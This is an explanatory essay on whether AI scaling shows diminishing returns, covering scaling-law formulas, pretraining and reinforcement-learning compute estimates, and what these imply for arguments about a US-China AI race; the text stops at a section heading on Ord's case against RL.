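# Does AI Scaling Show Diminishing Returns, and What Does That Mean for the Race Between States?

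## What do "scaling" and "diminishing returns" mean, and why do states care?

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a model by training it with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Much of the progress in large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has come from scaling. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) gives about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for the training of OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a roughly seventyfold increase per generation. When the computing power required grows this fast, the question is whether returns are diminishing, meaning that the next increase will improve the models less than the last one did. The answer matters to governments because, if computing power decides who has the best AI, a country with more chips than its rivals holds a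 strategic asset. That asset is worth much less if scaling has stopped working.

### From compute to loss

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Inference compute is the computing power used to run the model afterwards, including any long reasoning before it answers. Developers pay for training once and for inference every time somebody asks a question.

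The best-established results concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. (A later stage, reinforcement learning, makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempts at a task that score well.) The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, means that the right token typically got a probability of about 14%. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because the earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next.

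For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters, for example, cut the loss by about 5%, whether the model was small or large. A scaling law is a fitted formula like this, which predicts a model's performance from its size, data or compute. It summarizes experiments and is not guaranteed to hold outside the range tested. Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no floor, though they noted that the loss would have to level off before reaching zero.

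Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, which should correspond to the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training on limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

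The advice on how to divide compute between model size and data also changed. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a bit over three times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and "Chinchilla scaling" became the common name for the formula.

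Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. For any budget C there is a best split between size and data, and if a developer always picks that split, N and D drop out of the formula:

L(C) = L0 + A·C^(-a)

L0 is the floor, called E above. The rest, A·C^(-a) (where A is a new constant), is the reducible loss, the part of the prediction error that more compute or data can still remove. Lu (2026) derives a = αβ/(α + β) in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. Pearce and Song (2024) obtain a = 0.155 from the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*.

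That exponent is small. Ten to the power of −0.155 is 0.70, so each tenfold increase in compute leaves about 70% of the reducible loss in place. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses L0 = 1.7 and A = 1070, which give the following curve.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.291 | 1.991 | |
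| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so the steps get smaller in absolute terms. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly 90 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. A seventyfold jump in compute, like those between the GPT generations, would remove a little under half of the reducible loss.

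The exponent is not known to three decimal places. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the original fit and questioned its constants and confidence intervals. Using the corrected constants, Pearce and Song get a = 0.178, which means a halving takes about 50 times the compute rather than nearly 90. Kaplan and colleagues had reported a far smaller exponent, about 0.05, mostly because they left some parameters out of the count, worked with small models and fitted a curve without a floor. When Pearce and Song applied the same choices to the Chinchilla formula, its exponent fell to just under 0.07.

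The formula also assumes fixed training methods, but methods improve. Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher, yet the fitted formula puts its reducible loss more than a sixth lower. Getting the same drop from more compute alone would have taken three or four times as much. Effective compute accounts for such gains by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better methods since a reference date. Using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, Forethought calculates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and better methods add another factor of three, so effective compute grows about twelvefold. (Gundlach and colleagues start from a budget in dollars, so they also include gains from cheaper hardware.) At a = 0.155, a year of fourfold growth in training compute alone leaves 81% of the reducible loss, while twelvefold growth in effective compute leaves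 68%.

Sources disagree about how reassuring this is. Lu interprets diminishing returns as a growing need for energy, time and hardware, which the field can keep meeting as long as efficiency keeps doubling. *The Scaling Paradox* objects that better methods reduce the resources needed for any given level of performance, but those needs still rise just as steeply as performance improves. The two positions are compatible because yearly progress can stay fast while progress per unit of compute steadily declines, as has usually happened in the field.

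### Three claims under one phrase

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from their expensive new models. The economist Scott Sumner discussed the report on the economics site Econlib and recalled telling people in AI that feeding ever more data to language models must bring severe diminishing returns. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has followed scaling for years, replied in the comments that this was true and that everyone in AI should already have known it: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Researchers had measured the decline in detail, and companies were using the resulting power laws to design their models.

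The exchange didn't address Bloomberg's story because "diminishing returns" can mean at least three things. One is the built-in decline shown in the table above. It holds for every power law of this kind and held while GPT-3 was astonishing people, so it isn't evidence that anything has changed, though people still present it that way. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and finds that at the far end of the curve each tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. But the frontier models in that analysis cluster along the predicted trend, so "wall" overstates the result. Some of the flattening also comes from the exam itself, on which the fitted curve tops out near 95%.

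Another meaning is a shortfall, where a model performs worse than the fitted law predicts for its compute. Gwern's short note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that the phrase ought to mean this. Of the three meanings, only this one would be news about scaling itself. If a developer goes from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP with unchanged methods, the reducible loss should fall from 0.204 to about 0.143. If a well-run training run only brought it down to 0.17, the fitted law would no longer hold.

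Gwern went on to explain that it is hard to establish a shortfall from outside a company. A disappointing model might come from a training run that failed for technical reasons. It might have had only ten times its predecessor's compute, when earlier leaps had taken about a hundred times, so modest gains were to be expected. It might predict text as well as the scaling law says it should, yet do no better on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Or its benchmark scores might improve while users remain unimpressed. The rumours of late 2024 were consistent with any of these explanations, and Gwern did not claim to know which was right.

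In a third sense, diminishing returns means falling value, where each extra dollar brings less practical or economic benefit than the one before. Customers pay for what a model can do rather than for a lower loss, so value and loss can follow different curves. *The Scaling Paradox* judges the technical returns harshly but accepts that the financial returns may scale very well. If profits grow proportionally faster than spending, marginal returns increase, and the market ends up with a few firms that each invest as much as they can.

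In a hypothetical example from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Those are steep diminishing returns, since each additional 20 percentage points requires ten times more spending. Amodei still expects companies to invest heavily, because another tenfold increase may be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and that of a PhD. The logic is sound, because each step can be worth more than the last even when the performance gained per dollar falls sharply.

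### The race argument, link by link

A race argument is the claim that a state must develop AI fast, or must not slow down, because a rival would otherwise get ahead. Its best-known advocates are American officials and the heads of American AI companies, who usually name China as the rival. In the version based on scaling, the reasoning is that more compute produces better models, better models give the country that has them a lead, and a lead gives national power, so the country should not slow down.

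All of these premises have been stated publicly. Anthropic, in a 2026 paper on where the United States and China may stand in 2028, describes compute as the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, meaning those with the highest capability reached at a given date. In an essay excerpted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei writes that AI smarter than almost all humans will require millions of chips. On the step from models to a lead, Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, named access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. On the step from a lead to power, Amodei argues in another passage, reproduced in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems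 can help make smarter AI systems. All four statements come from one company, which competes with Chinese developers. They may still be right, but they are not independent evidence.

Philosophers have tried to state the argument more carefully, mostly to attack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions in it. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, is feasible soon. The second is that controlling AGI while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. The third is that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that some other actor is already racing or probably will. On these assumptions, a state's priorities are to avoid rules that slow its own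 frontier development and to try to slow its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that "race" hardly applies without a decisive advantage at the end, since the loser could catch up later.

Other critics have identified assumptions that usually go unstated. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) lists two: that states act more or less rationally for their own survival, and that they know what advanced AI could do for a military. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) questions the assumption that the state that builds AGI will be able to control it. Diminishing returns, in any sense, have no bearing on these assumptions.

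Each affects a different part of the rest of the chain. A shortfall would undermine the opening premise, that more compute gives better models. If the curve had broken, a stockpile of chips would no longer translate into a better model, and the argument would fail. The built-in decline is consistent with that premise, since the loss in the table never stops falling, but it affects the size of the lead. Falling value affects the premise about power, because a state could be clearly ahead on every test and get little wealth or weaponry from it. If value is rising instead, a seemingly trivial lead could matter a great deal.

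A "lead" can be measured in capability or in time, and arguments about the race usually don't distinguish the two carefully enough. If two countries use the same methods and the leader has ten times the follower's compute, the follower is one row higher in the table. Their losses differ by 0.087 when the leader is at 10²⁴ FLOP, but by 0.043 when the leader reaches 10²⁶ with the ratio unchanged. The capability gap, which is the difference between the two models' performance at one date, has therefore halved on this measure. Gundlach and colleagues argue from shrinking gaps of this kind that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. The lead in time is how long ago the leader had the performance that the follower has now. Suppose both countries' compute grows tenfold in the same fixed number of months. The follower then always reaches the leader's current performance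 that many months later, however flat the curve becomes, so the built-in decline can shrink the capability gap without shortening the lead in time.

The conclusion that the leader should not slow down also requires that the measures under discussion would meaningfully reduce its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes this. It puts the American compute advantage at tenfold and the effect of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 or 2%.

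## Has making pretraining runs larger stopped paying off?

Bloomberg's November 2024 story was one of several about the same three unreleased models. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes those reports, whose details came from anonymous employees. According to the reports, OpenAI's Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but its final improvement over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than its developers expected. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which performed worse than people there had expected given its size and cost.

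The heads of the companies disagreed in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "There is no wall." Amodei saw no sign of levelling off but added that it could happen at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to run a rival laboratory, called the 2010s the age of scaling and said the field was back in an age of discovery. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), a rebuttal from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, dismissed the concerns entirely.

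Gwern's point about smaller steps in compute applies to Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5 and which took only about ten times the compute of GPT-4. On the loss curve from the previous section, going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 lowers loss by about 0.12, while going from GPT-4 to Orion lowers it by about 0.04, a third as much. Disappointment that Orion didn't repeat the earlier jump therefore can't show that the scaling law failed, because the law predicts a smaller gain.

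### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 to a cool reception. According to the figures in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, it cost fifteen times as much as the older GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. That was reason enough for customers to stay away, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for the compute used to train it.

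tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, found a neat way to check. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, within eight months. Methods had little time to improve in between, so the differences in benchmark scores should mostly reflect compute. tmychow used that family to estimate what a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth, and then asked where GPT-4.5 ought to stand relative to GPT-4. It stood on the trend or above it.

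This is decent evidence against a shortfall, though the test is rough because the slope comes from one company's models and the point from another's. The test is also lenient because the trend covers only compute, and OpenAI had more than two years after training GPT-4 to improve its methods. A model with ten times the compute and two years of better methods should have been well above the trend line.

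GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that testers with good track records mostly considered it an incremental improvement. OpenAI hadn't scaled up pretraining for GPT-5, so the many people who took it as the next point on the scaling curve were mistaken. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. GPT-5 is therefore almost no evidence of what a larger pretraining run would have achieved.

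*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) discusses OpenAI's reasons for that choice. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining. New reinforcement learning techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustrative example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

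OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. But they needed a lot of testing, which is slow on a large model, and suitable training tasks were scarce. Meanwhile, Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. So OpenAI pushed a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. Its spending on research and development compute still rose, from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to roughly $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the 2024 compute went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers.

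### The large runs of 2026

Along with its explanation, Epoch AI forecast that if the move away from pretraining was temporary, GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

The retreat ended. In an April 2026 interview quoted in Thompson's *GPT-6* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as "a new base, as a new pre-train". GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said it came from the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

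OpenAI gave the number of chips but not the number of operations, which can be roughly estimated. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, perform 10²⁷ operations in just under four months. In Thompson's timeline, pretraining ran from about January to July, so Astra probably used 10²⁷ FLOP or somewhat more, in line with Epoch AI's forecast.

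It is harder to say whether the extra compute paid off. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of model capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and OpenAI's previous best, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 162. Astra's four-point gain over Sol took two months, which is faster than the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year. But the gain can't be attributed to pretraining alone, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

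Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is the more telling case. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the score on the company's internal version of the ECI rose from about 153 to about 161 in two months. A gain of that size had previously taken half a year. The slope of Anthropic's fitted trend increased by a factor of 1.9 or 4.3, depending on which earlier model marks the break.

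Anthropic credits human research for Mythos Preview's jump above the trend and keeps the details secret. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspects larger or better pretraining and guesses that it took about 10²⁷ FLOP. One detail in Forecasting AI Futures' account suggests that size mattered. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, landed on the old trend. Leaked material placed Mythos Preview in a new tier above the Opus models, so of two models from the same company in the same month, only the larger beat the trend. Outsiders rarely get anything closer to a controlled comparison, but Anthropic may have kept its new methods for the larger model, which could also explain the difference.

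| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Forethought's figure |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | ten times GPT-4, as in tmychow |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 10²⁷ | Greenblatt's guess |

The training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), is still the largest on Epoch AI's list of known runs, which shows how little companies disclose about later models. Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that this compute doubles every 5.2 months and that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Compute for the best models has grown more slowly than for the largest ones.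 If Greenblatt's guess is right, it rose fiftyfold in the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, or about 3.6-fold a year.

Grok also shows that adding compute without equally good methods improves models less than the trend suggests. Transformer reported that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Grok 5 was due in early 2026 with 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4. It had still not been released in December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In November Musk had conceded that the interim Grok 4.8 was worse than Claude Opus 5.5. SpaceXAI owns the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, and lets Anthropic use some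 of its computing power under agreements that cover about 325,000 GPUs. Yet SpaceXAI does not have the best model, so having more chips does not necessarily put a country ahead.

### What scores say about compute

Individual releases mix too many causes, so it helps to look at thousands of models at once. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, took about 5,000 existing evaluations of openly downloadable models and ran some 2,000 more themselves, on six benchmarks. They asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the best post-training of the day. To answer that, they fitted a curve that should have 98% of the models at each level of compute beneath it:

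q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, the attainable scores were 83% on following instructions (IFEval), 70% on a mixed set of hard tasks (BBH), 56% on the exam MMLU-Pro, 54% on competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), 54% on multi-step reasoning about stories (MUSR) and 42% on graduate-level science (GPQA).

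They then split the models into four periods, ending in March 2025, fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models beneath the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The relation between compute and the best attainable score held, which is evidence against the idea that the law had failed. Newer post-training hardly raised the best score a given amount of pretraining could reach on those four tests, so a developer who wanted a higher score still needed a bigger run.

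Small models nearly caught up with larger ones in mathematics but stayed far behind on MMLU-Pro, an exam that depends more on knowledge. In a separate fit by model size and date, the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the dataset, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues also found that freshly pretrained models already score close to the best attainable level on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics, where post-training adds a lot. A company that cared mostly about mathematics and code in 2025 therefore had good reason to spend additional money on something other than pretraining.

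The study's S-shaped curve has to level off, so the levelling is an assumption, not a finding. On the next period's models, the curve's average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, a smaller improvement than one might expect over the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignores compute. Most of the models are also far smaller than those at the frontier. Zhang and colleagues got a similar shape when they fitted closed frontier models with known compute on GPQA, but this dataset can't show what happens at 10²⁷ FLOP.

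*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* does make claims about that range, but with much weaker evidence. Its MMLU-Pro curve runs through two models, Llama 3 70B at 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at 10²⁵. Both compute figures look wrong. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule means roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for Claude 4.1, but 10²⁵ is half the compute of GPT-4, which seems too low for a leading model of 2025.

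The paper also takes α = 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues and applies it to compute, although in their formula α is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is 0.155. Using 0.34 instead means that each tenfold increase in compute would leave 46% of the reducible loss rather than 70%, so the paper's curve will probably reach its ceiling too early. The headline gain of one or two points per tenfold increase summarizes a series that falls from about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

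Even with perfect inputs, the exam scores couldn't support the conclusion, because a model that scores 90% can gain at most ten more points. The paper estimates that going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute and presents this as a poor return, but that step halves the number of wrong answers. The same improvement in the odds of a right answer would raise a model's score on a harder exam from 50% to 68%, which nobody would take as a sign that scaling had stalled.

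CSET's *Scaling AI* (2023) had forecast a flattening much earlier. It estimated that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise it to 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%. Each tenfold increase in the budget would therefore remove 20% to 30% of the remaining failures, which is a power law much like the one for loss.

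As a prediction about the industry, this has held up poorly. CSET saw initial signs that growth in compute for the largest models was slowing, but Epoch AI's series shows no lasting slowdown. CSET was more accurate about the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of them used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The pass rates described what more spending alone would achieve with the methods of the time, and CSET itself pointed out that inventive users had already beaten them. Models have since moved beyond short programming exercises without any company spending a trillion dollars to get there. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours.

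### Which explanation fits

The reason pretraining stalled in 2024 and 2025 matters to a government that counts chips. If the scaling law had failed, more chips would add little to pretraining. If good text had run short, the limit on pretraining would be data rather than chips. If companies got better returns by spending the money elsewhere, chips kept their value but were put to another use. And if companies lacked large enough clusters, a shortage of chips was holding them back.

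The timing strongly supports the explanation that OpenAI lacked large enough clusters. You estimates that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the next hundredfold step after GPT-4, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half the stock, for three months, while customers and experiments needed the same chips. Even GPT-4.5 had to be trained across several clusters. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster".

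According to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre could do that many runs each month by December 2025. That is over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two and a half months. The large models of 2026 came soon after. You's forecast was that no new pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, so if the estimates for 2026 are right, companies reached that size sooner than You expected.

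The money explanation fits nearly as well, and the two are hard to separate because both constraints loosened in the same year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon cost as much as pretraining. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in 2025 that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", meaning that companies would go back to bigger pretraining runs once each further gain from reasoning also took a tenfold increase in compute.

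A shortage of data explains less of the stall, but it may explain the next one. At Chinchilla's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, a run of GPT-4.5's size needs about 26 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates, according to Longterm Wiki, that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that they will run out between 2026 and 2032. So enough text existed in 2024, though a company might not have collected and cleaned enough of it. OpenAI had also tried pretraining Orion on synthetic data, which is text written by other models, and found that it made Orion too similar to its predecessors.

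The spare supply of training data is shrinking. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs nearly 60 trillion tokens at the same ratio, and 300 trillion tokens are enough for about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a size that runs will reach in two years if they grow fivefold a year. Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), expects the shortage sooner because frontier models are becoming sparser, meaning that they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Sparsity makes compute go further but increases the data needed by about the same factor. Nesov estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and thinks there is still enough data for a model of that size. By 2028, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 4.5 times more data than is available. The shortage might cut the gain in effective compute over those two years from thirtyfold to twentyfold.

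According to gdymind's notes from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, a speaker from Google's Gemini team doubted that data is running out, since Gemini had trained on only a portion of the available video. It is unclear whether video can replace text as training data for knowledge-heavy tests.

Most of the public evidence suggests that the scaling law itself hasn't failed. GPT-4.5 landed on the trend, Zhang and colleagues' curves held from one period to the next, and OpenAI went on to a larger run knowing exactly how GPT-4.5 had turned out. This doesn't prove that the law still holds, because OpenAI hasn't said how Astra's compute was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and companies sometimes make expensive mistakes.

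AI companies could settle most of the argument with charts they probably already have. Before a large run, a developer trains a series of small models and extrapolates their loss to predict the large model's. If the large model's loss on text it has never seen is higher than predicted, scaling has fallen short of the trend. If that gap appears only once the developer has to repeat its training text, the cause is a shortage of data. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. With training text capped at 300 trillion tokens, the part of the loss due to limited data stays at about 0.036 however large the model becomes. If there is no gap, the scaling law still holds, and the stall came from limits on budgets and data centers.

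Outsiders will have to rely on release dates and chip counts, which could mislead them again. Epoch AI found that longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. Compute growth may therefore slow for reasons unrelated to returns. OpenAI intends to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If methods don't change, a fourfold increase in pretraining compute should remove about a fifth of the reducible loss. If the next model gains clearly less than that, the first explanation to check will be the shortage of text that Nesov expects from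 2027.

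## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning keep the returns up?

While pretraining stalled, OpenAI's models kept improving on an unchanged base. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of those gains to post-training and growing compute for reinforcement learning (RL) alone. Figures published in late 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, support this explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that the loss of OpenAI's base models differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and only began to improve steadily with GPT-5.3. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, so part of this plateau may be an artefact. Still, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since reasoning models appeared, so something other than pretraining was clearly improving the models. It is harder to establish how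 much compute those gains took and how much longer they can continue.

### Two ways to spend the compute

RL needs tasks that a program or a grading rubric can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 16 attempts at each problem and a checker scores them. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are right. The training software subtracts the average, 0.25, from each score, which leaves +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so training needs problems that the model solves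 only some of the time.

Office work takes more preparation. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a data company might build a clone of PowerPoint for a model to practise in and hire consultants and designers to write the grading rubric. Tasks must also be easy to repeat. The podcaster Dwarkesh suggests in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this is one reason models have been slower to master ordinary websites than code. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout.

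After a model is trained, its users can also use more inference compute on each question. The model can write a longer chain of thought, the working it produces before its answer, which lets it try an approach, find an error and start again. Or it can make many separate attempts, from which a checker picks one that works. Spending on inference had plenty of room to grow. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) recalls that training costs had grown rapidly while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a penny.

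### Why a straight line can be expensive

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line on both charts, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such a chart makes progress appear to require much less compute than it does.

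On the inference chart, a hundredfold increase in compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. If answering a question at 20% accuracy costs $1, then 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100, so the first 30-point gain costs an extra $9 and the second an extra $90.

This has a simple explanation when the compute is used for repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A problem the model solves one time in ten needs about seven attempts for an even chance, and one it solves one time in a thousand needs about 700. If a benchmark has roughly the same number of problems for each tenfold drop in the success rate, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems.

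Forethought cites an experiment, *Large Language Monkeys*, that ran models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best result. The scores rose in nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%, much like o1's. Forethought guesses that o1 does better than this kind of brute force, but the shape of the curve can't show that it does.

Costs rose sharply when OpenAI tested o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The most expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheap version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would have done the same work for about $3.

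### Ord's case against RL

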